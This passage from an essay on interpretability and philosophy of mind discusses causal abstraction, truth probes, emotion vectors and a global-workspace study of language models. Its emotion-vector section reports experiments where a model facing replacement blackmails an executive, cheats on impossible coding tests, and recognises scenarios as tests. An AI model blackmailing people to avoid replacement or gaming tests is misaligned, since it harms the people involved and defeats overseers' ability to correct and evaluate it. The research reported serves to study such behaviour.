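followed by an output of *p* + *q*. This network adds correctly, but neither unit holds *S*. The base produces (3, 3) and the source (12, 3). Copying *p* alone gives an output of 15, and copying *q* alone leaves it at 6.

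An alignment map can recover *S* from the two units together:

(*p*, *q*) → ((2*p* + *q*)/3, (*p* + 2*q*)/3).

The map outputs two numbers, *S* and *z*, in that order. It turns the base's activations into (3, 3) and the source's into (9, 6). Copying *S* from the source to the base gives (9, 3). Running the map backwards turns this into *p* = 15 and *q* = −3, and the network outputs 12.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general requirement as

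τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)).

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the simple model and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's states into the model's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the model. "Run" means working out the value of every variable. So intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the simple model. This is a stricter requirement than a biconditional, because the bridge principle must also be right about what would happen if somebody changed the network's state.

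Researchers test many pairs of inputs and measure interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the simple model's prediction. They rarely work out the map by hand. One method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the map in small steps until the swaps produce the predicted outputs. In the original version, the map could only rotate the space of activations. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough for a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both pairs match or neither does). No group of individual neurons in that network corresponded to "the first pair matches".

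### A map that fits any network

If a computer may adjust the map until the swaps work, the map itself might be doing the work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this danger is as bad as it could be when nothing limits the map. Take any procedure that solves a task. Some alignment map links it to the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, provided that:

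- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as strings of text can;
- no layer gives two different inputs exactly the same activations;
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the procedure's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The second condition gives every input its own activations, so a map can in principle identify which inputs a researcher has combined in a swap. The third puts every output within reach, so the map can then set the activations to produce whatever answer the procedure requires. Such a map is more like an answer key than a translation. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting that needs perfect information about the network. The theorem shows that the map exists, but not that anyone could find it.

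One experiment tested what can be found in practice by using small neural networks that run both forwards and backwards as the maps. On the task of comparing two pairs, rotations had worked much less well in the network's third layer, as though the answers about each pair were hard to reach there. This difference between layers disappeared with the more flexible neural-network maps. The most flexible of them also scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights.

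The researchers then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed procedure has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Flexible maps nevertheless aligned the procedure with models of every size, and reached 100 per cent alignment on models with random weights.

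The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but in these experiments the maps produced perfect scores even when it couldn't. A procedure cannot explain how a network does something it is unable to do, so much of the perfect scores must come from the maps themselves. Hewitt and Liang's larger probes had the same problem when they learned random tags.

The flexible maps scored only about 50 per cent for a procedure that copies the first object and then computes a yes-or-no answer in one step. The researchers suspect that the maps were still too small. But even a perfect score from this kind of map means very little, because the map can also score perfectly on an untrained network.

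### Two algorithms in one small network

Problems can also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list and check the candidate explanations. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

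The researchers tested just two candidate algorithms on this network and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They then started from the network instead and looked for parts of it that could compute the answer alone. They found 85, which could each be interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways on average.

These numbers are a little high as a measure of disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But anyone who wants to intervene on a network needs to know where the algorithm is, and two different algorithms did pass the test perfectly. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic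 gates at once reduced the number of perfect mappings, up to about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. This answer is reasonable for an engineer, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether a network's judgement depends on a particular concept, since one mapping may include that concept and another may not.

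Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that each network contains one true explanation of its behaviour, and that a proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations layer by layer. If they are right, the tests are at fault. However, an explanation in terms of "the two shapes match" does not specify which activations count as a match, and specifying them requires an alignment map.

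### Spoons, rocks and pendulums

Nagel needed non-formal conditions to tell important reductions from trivial ones, and philosophers who replaced his derivations with mappings faced the same problem. Patrick Suppes, in "What Is a Scientific Theory?" (1967), treated a theory as a collection of mathematical structures. On this view, psychology would reduce to physiology if, for every structure that fits the psychological theory, someone could construct one with the same form within physiology. The reduction would not require translating psychological terms such as "pain" into terms about neurons.

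C. Ulises Moulines objected in 1984 that a mapping between the structures of two theories might be merely "ad hoc", because theories about unrelated things could have matching structures. For example, a pendulum making small swings obeys the same equation as the charge in a simple circuit with a coil and a capacitor, but nobody thinks the theory of pendulums reduces to the theory of circuits. Moulines wanted a reduction to include a link between the things the theories describe, such as the claim that a gas consists of molecules.

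The mathematician Max Newman had made a more radical objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we learn from science only about the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things whose own nature we cannot know. Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure you choose. Suppose a theorist claims that three things stand in an order, from first to last. A spoon, the moon and Tuesday satisfy her claim, because the relation can simply be the list of pairs (spoon, moon), (moon, Tuesday) and (spoon, Tuesday). Unless she specifies which relation she means, she has claimed only that there are at least three things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

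Hilary Putnam applied similar reasoning to computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A, B, A, B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states in four minutes. If "A" means the rock's first or third state and "B" means its second or fourth, the rock has gone through the machine's states in the right order. Putnam concluded that an ordinary object implements every automaton of this simple kind. If he is right, it is uninformative to say that the brain implements one.

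In these arguments, choosing the mapping freely reduces a claim about structure to little more than a claim about quantity. Newman's argument requires enough objects, and Putnam's requires enough distinct states. The theorem about neural networks similarly requires enough units and different activations for every input.

Chalmers replied to Putnam that the rock's mapping covers only what happened during those four minutes. He argued that a real implementation must also match the computation in other circumstances, and must have separate parts that affect one another as the parts of the computation do. Causal abstraction includes both requirements, because it tests what happens when researchers change one variable and leave the rest alone. Geiger and colleagues read the 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's because an unrestricted map passes even this causal test, which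 was supposed to exclude the rock.

They accept the consequence. They hold that any map that allows this kind of control shows that the network implements the procedure, at least in a minimal sense, but that not every true claim of implementation explains much. The difficulty is then to determine which maps explain, and researchers have several ways of trying to do this.

### Is a simple map enough?

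The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps or rotations. The practical argument for this is that a network's next layer begins with weighted sums of activations, so it can easily use information available in linear form. In the language model with 410 million parameters, Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything, while the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

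However, linear maps miss concepts that a network encodes in another way. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. They knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't rule one out.

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how with a thought experiment about grammar. Suppose one activation, *n*, controls the verb, which is plural if *n* is positive and singular if it is negative. Another, *g*, is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and no later part of the network uses it. Both phrases are singular, so *n* is −1 for each. Now use the linear map

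(*n*, *g*) → (*g*, *n* − *g*).

Suppose a map turns gender *g* and number *n* into the pair (*g*, *n* − *g*). "The man" becomes (−1, 0) and "the woman" becomes (1, −2). Copying the first value from "the woman" to "the man" gives (1, 0). Running the map backwards gives *g* = 1 and *n* = 1, so the verb becomes plural. This happens because the swap keeps *n* − *g* fixed, so changing *g* also changes *n*. The apparent effect of gender on the verb comes from the map, not the network.

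The researchers call this a parasite feature. They found one for gender and verb number in a real language model, and a less obvious case in arithmetic. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does the same, copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is very good at these sums. The researchers found one that worked well by using a map that could also stretch and skew two dimensions after rotating. In a plot of those two dimensions, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. For the genuine connection between subject number and verb number, the corresponding directions could be aligned.

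*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists further restrictions, such as giving each variable a separate part of the system and changing several variables at once, and describes them as partial safeguards. A limit on complexity is therefore only a convention if researchers adopt it simply because linear maps are easy to train, but it has evidence behind it if they show that maps within the limit fit trained networks and fail on untrained ones. This comparison checks how much the map itself contributes to the fit.

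### Naturalness and agreement between networks

Another proposal is to allow only mappings that pick out natural groupings. "Solid" names a natural grouping, whereas "the first or the third physical state of this rock" seems contrived. David Lewis defended a distinction of this sort in the 1980s, partly in reply to Putnam. This restriction would exclude the rock mapping, and probably most mappings that work like answer keys.

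Nobody has a test for naturalness that works on a layer of activations. People judge what is natural by the concepts they already have, which may be a poor guide to a network. Geiger and colleagues note that interventions alone cannot distinguish natural maps from contrived ones, because a contrived map gives as much control as a natural one. They suggest looking for states that are native to how the system works and learns. This is sensible advice, but to follow it researchers must rely on other evidence, such as whether a simple map suffices. Until someone develops a separate test, calling a map "natural" mostly restates a judgement based on that other evidence.

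Agreement across models is easier to check. If researchers train several networks separately and the same kind of mapping works in all of them, the mapping is less likely to depend on an accident of one network. But this test would also reject a mapping that correctly describes an unusual way one network does something.

Requiring agreement across networks may also let through misleading maps. Sutter and colleagues found the parasite feature for gender and verb number in other language models as well. Any competent model of English is likely to have a direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that affects the verb, and a map can join them. Agreement across networks is evidence about the world rather than a convention, but it may show only that several networks contain the directions needed to build a misleading map.

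### Predicting what the map has not seen

A mapping between a network and a concept should generalize beyond the examples used to train it. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on prompts with one set of names. It looked perfect on ordinary test data, which shared names with the training data, but its accuracy was low on prompts with different names. The map had not captured a general variable for who gives something to whom.

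Geiger and colleagues put most weight on testing whether a mapping generalizes to new cases. Suppose a child can say whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If she really represents sameness, she should also be able to do this with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task. For instance, a question about whether a price falls between two numbers might use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

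Testing on new inputs takes more work than the other remedies, because someone has to decide which inputs are new in a way that matters. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes the related point that exact abstractions assume a fixed environment but leave their dependence on it unspecified. A failure can also be hard to interpret, because the map may be spurious or the network may have a real mechanism that works only for familiar names. In the second case, the bridge principle is true within a narrower range, like the bridge principle for temperature.

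This remedy is more than a convention, because researchers choose the range but not the result. It works best when rival bridges predict different results. More sentences of the same kind would not expose the parasite features, which also passed on examples kept out of training. The supposed link between gender and number fails a much simpler test. It predicts that the model will continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are", but a competent model of English continues it with "is".

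It is harder to tell from the model's answers whether the carrying variable is real, because people who carry the one get the same answers. But if two dimensions hold the carry, the model should add badly without them. When the researchers removed them, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. The model can evidently add 27 and 64 without the variable that the mapping found, though other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, as in the experiments on self-repair, and the model might still carry the one in some non-linear form.

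## Can a network's internal states be linked to belief, desire and emotion?

People explain one another's actions by what they believe and want. A man takes an umbrella because he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, which relate a person to a proposition such as *it will rain*. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers argues that researchers should look for propositional attitudes in AI systems, not only for single concepts. He calls this project propositional interpretability.

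A list of active concepts leaves out which proposition a model represents and what attitude, such as belief or desire, it has toward that proposition. "Kill" and "humans" may both be active whether the model represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even when the proposition is known, the attitude may not be, and a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

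Some features may not correspond to concepts. In an earlier Claude model, researchers found a feature that is active when the model flatters people. Chalmers points out that someone can be a flatterer without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may mark a habit of flattering people rather than a thought about flattery.

His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to f8 will probably win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and endlessly many similar things. One option is to log only the currently active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations. This would leave out the attitudes stored in its weights,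 which resemble a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France.

Jiahai Feng and colleagues made a start in 2024 by training three probes, one to detect names in a text, one to detect countries, and one to match names to countries. Together, the probes can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But researchers have to choose the type of proposition in advance, and the method doesn't extend to goals.

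### Solving for Karl

Thought logging is a version of a problem that David Lewis set in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing about his mind, could work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem a year earlier, but he allowed only behaviour as evidence. AI researchers come close to having the complete physical information about a network that Lewis imagined having about Karl, although nobody has it about a real person.

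Behaviour alone doesn't determine what someone believes and wants. A chess player who gives up her queen may want to win and believe the sacrifice is sound, or want to lose and believe it is a blunder. Lewis proposed several principles for choosing between such interpretations. His principle of charity is to assume that a person believes roughly what their evidence supports. His rationalisation principle is to assume that a person's beliefs and desires give them good reasons for what they do. If the chess player has just read a book recommending the sacrifice, charity favours the first interpretation.

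A theory of content tries to explain in general what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. According to Chalmers, most such theories rely on information and use, the first two of Harding's criteria for a representation. Information and use roughly match Lewis's principles of charity and rationalisation. On a use principle, for example, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

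A probe gives evidence only that a network's internal state carries certain information. To show that the state is a belief, a researcher also needs evidence that the network uses that information, and has to rule out that the state is a goal or a supposition with the same content.

Evidence that a model uses an internal state can also fall short of showing that the state is a belief. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues located the part of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in", and edited it so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

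### Four conditions for belief

In 2024 Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set them out:

- Accuracy: the states are mostly true, at least on matters where we would expect the system to be right.
- Coherence: they fit together logically, so a system that represents a statement as true represents its negation as false.
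- Uniformity: the same kind of state works across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- Use: the system normally relies on the states in producing its output.

Most of the evidence comes from probes that classify statements as true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained such probes in 2023, mostly on simple affirmative statements about subjects such as cities and animals, and the probes did well on subjects that were not in their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes failed on negated statements, like "Paris is not the capital of France", which showed that the probes were not detecting a general representation of truth.

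Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in 2024. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional part of the activation space. In their account, a statement's activations differ from the average by roughly

*t* × *g* + *t* × *n* × *p*,

where *t* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *n* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. *g* is a general truth direction, and *p* is a direction whose sign depends on whether the statement is negated.

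A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction *g* + *p*. Suppose *g* is (3, 0) and *p* is (0, 4), so the probe's direction is (3, 4). A true negated statement has the activations (3, −4), which score 9 − 16 = −7, so the probe classifies it as false. A false negated statement has the activations (−3, 4), which score −9 + 16 = +7, so the probe classifies it as true. The probe misclassifies every negated statement, even though the activations contain the information needed to classify them correctly. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can learn *g* alone, which classifies both kinds correctly.

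Friedman and Duede find the second direction, *p*, troubling because people don't seem to have a spare representation of truth that they use only some of the time. But *p* can be interpreted simply as tracking whether a statement would be true without the "not". It equals *t* × *n*, which is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated). A network that computes whether "Paris" and "France" go together before it processes the "not" would need something like *p*. This interpretation also means that a probe trained on affirmative statements could be detecting only which words go together.

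Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had better evidence for accuracy and uniformity. In large enough models, they found directions that separated true from false statements on one subject and also did so on others. Yuntai Bao and colleagues reported in 2025 that not all language models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently, especially under negation. In their tests, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically more complex ones and on answers to questions.

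Coherence is an easy condition to meet. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, without telling the probe which statements were true. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that many features unrelated to truth meet that condition. When they added a character called Alice and her opinion to each text, the method could find her opinion. Alice's opinions are as consistent under negation as the truth is, so coherence is evidence of belief only when the other conditions are also met.

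Use is the hardest condition to establish. Marks and Tegmark added their truth direction to a model's activations while it processed a false statement, and the model became more likely to label the statement true. The direction therefore affects how the model labels statements, but a belief should also affect advice, plans and answers to other questions. Kenneth Li and colleagues came closer in 2023 by shifting activations inside a model called Alpaca while it answered questions about popular misconceptions. Its score for truthful answers rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Widely believed answers to such questions are often false, so the result favours the label "true" over "widely believed". However, the researchers had found the directions using other questions from the same collection. Friedman and Duede report that Simon Goldstein and Levinstein still regard the evidence on use as unclear.

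At best, the larger models meet the first three conditions on simple factual statements and the fourth in a few tasks. In those tasks, this is enough for a one-way bridge principle: if a statement scores high on the direction, the model treats it as true.

### Desire and intention

Researchers can use lists of true and false statements to look for beliefs, but they have no equivalent for desires. To label texts by what a model wanted while processing them, they would already need to know its desires. In "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?", Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations by the standards of the main philosophical theories, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that desires require.

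Friedman and Duede compare this with the approach of Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who treat desire as a cluster of features. A system that desires something typically acts to get it, takes pleasure in seeming to get it, notices information that bears on it and believes it is good. It has the desire if it has enough of these features. Researchers might find some of them, such as noticing relevant information, inside a network. Others appear in what a system chooses when its options change. Pleasure needs its own bridge principle before anyone can use it as evidence of desire.

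The evidence for intention is more specific. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied how one of its models wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

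The philosopher Iwan Williams compared features like these with five marks of human intentions: they work to bring about their content, can concern the distant future, can be abstract, involve commitment, and form part of larger plans. He also considered function vectors, which researchers extract from a model given a few examples of a task and which make the model perform that task. He found support for the idea that these representations work to bring about their content and can be abstract. He also found some support for their concerning the distant future, since they can concern words at least ten positions ahead. Commitment was more doubtful, because a rhyme the model doesn't use still influences how it writes the line, whereas a person who has made up her mind stops considering the alternatives.

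Friedman and Duede reply that people often don't. A walker who intends to reach a summit may choose the route that makes it easiest to turn back, so her fallback plan affects how she carries out the first. This is a good objection to using commitment as a simple test, but it gives no extra reason to think that the model has intentions. Planning the end of a line of verse is also much more limited than planning a week.

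### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in 2025 by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write stories about characters who felt each one, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. They then averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. To reduce patterns unrelated to emotion, they also removed the components that explained half the variation in activations on a set of neutral dialogues. They called the resulting direction for each emotion an emotion vector.

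The vectors responded to more than the wording of a message. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the dose. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, despite the cheerful tone. The main axis along which the vectors varied also correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

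Sofroniew and colleagues did not find that arrangement surprising, and expected that much simpler methods might reproduce it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a simpler method using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with. The original stories were not public, so he used stories about 12 emotions, written by another model to the same instructions. He averaged the vectors of all the words in each story, which ignores word order. When a story about one emotion was compared with a story about a different emotion, the averages ranked the right story higher 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

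A story about grief shares vocabulary with other stories about grief even if it never uses the word "grief", so successful classification is weak evidence that a model represents grief. The Tylenol test is harder to explain by shared vocabulary, because only a number changed. Barenholtz also says that his comparison doesn't cover the effects of interventions, which are the main evidence for the emotion vectors.

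In the first of these, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and calculated an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points would raise an activity's chance of being chosen from 50 to about 77 per cent.

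They then had the model play an email assistant that is about to be replaced. It learns that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone, so the researchers used an earlier version, which blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. Adding a small multiple of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the results don't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

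In another experiment, researchers asked the model to write code that would pass impossible tests. Its rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent as they went from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it. In one example where it cheated with the vector added, its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

These experiments provide evidence that the vector carries information and that the network uses it. They leave some doubt about the label "desperation", because desperate characters in stories also tend to face danger and deadlines, so the vector may represent urgency as well. Researchers could test this by comparing it with a vector from stories in which people work calmly to meet a deadline.

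More importantly, a bridge principle could link a vector to the concept of an emotion or to the emotion itself. The evidence supports the claim that the model represents the concept of desperation, which is different from the claim that the model is desperate. The vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as to those of the assistant. The model has one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, but neither set is specific to the assistant. The vectors also track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas someone who has had bad news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

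The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about other things. The classifier scored well above chance on new dialogues of the same kind. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that a lasting emotional state, if there is one, takes a form their method would miss. They also noted that a language model can look back at earlier text, so it might reproduce an emotion consistently without storing it all the time.

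Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour modelled on that of emotional people and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that the model feels anything, that its mechanisms resemble those in the brain, or that the vectors are the only causes of the blackmail and cheating. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly treats the findings as evidence about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Many human emotions are also about something. A person is usually afraid of something or afraid that something will happen, but an active "afraid" vector doesn't identify what.

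### A workspace of things the model could say

A second Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), concerns conscious access, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. Baars proposed that the brain has a global workspace, which only a small selection of information enters at any time. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, starting from what a model could put into words.

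Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. For each layer they computed

*J* = the average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*,

where *h* is the layer's activation vector and *h*_final is the vector in the last layer. The average is over many positions in a thousand texts. *J* is a grid of numbers, and multiplying an activation vector by it estimates that vector's usual effect on the last layer. The model's own final step then converts the result into a score for every word or part of a word in its vocabulary. The highest scores show what the activations generally dispose the model to say, even if it doesn't say it this time.

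The averaging separates a general readiness to use a word from the word's role in a particular sentence. For example, when a model counted to five after being told to introspect deeply, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the answer.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, describe further results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The representations that the lens picks out account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, these representations included 9 and then 7. In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" among these representations while the model processed a Spanish passage. The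 model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "Franc" instead of "Peseta" when asked for the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues assume the usual bridge principle from experiments on people, that information is consciously accessible when a system can report it. The representations they picked out by this criterion also met others. The model could maintain them on request and use them in reasoning, and when the researchers suppressed them, it remained fluent but became worse at complex reasoning. These properties might not have occurred together, so finding them together is evidence that the group of representations is more than a product of the method.

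"Report" means something slightly different here. A volunteer who says that she saw a face is reporting her experience. The lens finds activations that make the word "Spanish" more likely, but a model that answers "Spanish" is describing the passage, not its own state. Results like these support a bridge to availability for speech and reasoning much more directly than a bridge to awareness of one's own states.

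They also don't settle whether there is any experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. On Dehaene and Naccache's theory, being conscious of information is the same thing as that information entering the workspace. This makes the bridge an identity, and if they are right, a machine with a suitable workspace would be conscious. They still urge caution, noting that the model has no body, no lasting memory of events and little of the self-sustaining activity that keeps information active in the brain. They regard some other differences, such as the brain's specialised cells, as irrelevant. Anyone who applies the theory to machines has to decide which features of the human workspace belong in the bridge. Experiments on people don't settle this, because in people the features occur together.

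### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede argue that probes cannot distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance. A barrister, for example, may take it for granted throughout a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptances can guide behaviour, fit together and cover many subjects, so a state might meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still not be a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by how they change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to the next, while acceptances depend on what is at stake. The barrister, for instance, stops taking her client's innocence for granted when she has to decide whether to lend him her car.

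The usual lists of true and false statements cannot reveal this difference, because they do not vary the evidence or the stakes. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start by studying behaviour across many kinds of conversation, instructions and tools, much as Krakauer and colleagues recommended for neuroscience. They also want severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false.

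One of their examples is a study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked language models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then observed related choices, such as which utensils they picked. After the models debated or read about a topic, both their stated views and choices often shifted. Anyone deploying a model needs to know this, and the finding holds whether or not the views were beliefs.

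The best reply is that the objection applies to the inputs researchers have used, not to probes themselves. A researcher can vary the evidence and the stakes while reading a probe. Suppose a model has to judge whether some mushrooms are edible, either for a quiz or for a dinner. If its score on the truth direction falls when only the stakes rise, the state looks like acceptance. If the score changes only when the model gets new information about the mushrooms, the state looks more like belief. Friedman and Duede rightly say that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself, but that doesn't show it can't be done.

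Behaviour alone would be hard to interpret in the same case. A model that refuses to serve the mushrooms may doubt that they are edible, or may think they are edible but be unwilling to take the risk. It is an old problem that many pairs of beliefs and desires can explain the same action, and a measurement inside the network could help to solve it. Behaviour can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario. Friedman and Duede are right that researchers should vary the situation before they call a state a belief. Their argument for putting behaviour ahead of internal measurements is weaker, since interpreting the mushroom experiment requires both.

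### Can the machinery explain the mind away?

Some critics think the search for such links is misguided. In "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022), Murray Shanahan argued that a model that answers "Neil Armstrong" when asked who first walked on the moon doesn't really know anything about the moon. In his view, it has calculated which words are likely to follow the question.

Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street examine two arguments of this general kind in "Deflating Deflationism" (2025). One is that humanlike performance in language models is not robust, because it breaks down when the task changes slightly. The other is that the behaviour has causes that give no reason to suppose a mind is behind it. They conclude that both arguments are serious challenges but that neither is decisive.

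Work on truth directions shows why failures of robustness need careful interpretation. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, but this was partly a flaw in the probes, since better probes succeeded on some of the same models. When the model itself fails, as did the one edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the failure is evidence that it lacks a particular belief, not that it has no beliefs.

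The argument from causes works when the rival explanation competes with the mental one. Barenholtz's word vectors provide a competing explanation because they can classify many of the stories without representing any character's feelings. The claim that a model only predicts words usually doesn't compete with a mental explanation. A complete account of Karl's nerve cells would explain every movement he makes, yet Lewis still expected to find beliefs in him. Similarly, a model might predict that the next words are "Neil Armstrong" by using a state that meets the conditions for belief. Researchers would have to find out whether it does.

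Chalmers suggests that researchers can avoid some of this dispute by using less demanding notions. For example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal, in a sense that doesn't require a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly accept that everyday practice gives some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, as long as those terms assume little about what a mind is. Later evidence could overturn that reason, and they advise more caution about conscious experience. The same distinction applies to emotion. "The model was desperate" may mean that a representation of desperation changed what the model did, which the steering experiments support. It may also mean that the model felt desperate. The model's reports of its feelings are poor evidence for that, because it learned to write from text in which people described their own.

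## What if human concepts do not fit what is inside the network?

Researchers found a good fit for the Othello network by replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". A fitting human concept may not always exist. A network might do a task well without computing anything that corresponds to the concept people use for it, or it might compute something useful that no language has a word for.

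Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives an astronomical example of the first problem. He uses "bridge principle" in a different sense, for the links between a network and the part of the world it models. In his example, they include the rule that turns a date into an input number and the rule for reading the outputs as a position in the sky. Such links can be conventions or software, and he counts them as part of the system if they are in place before anyone uses it and run automatically. A bridge principle in Nagel's sense would instead connect a description of the network's activations to a term from astronomy.

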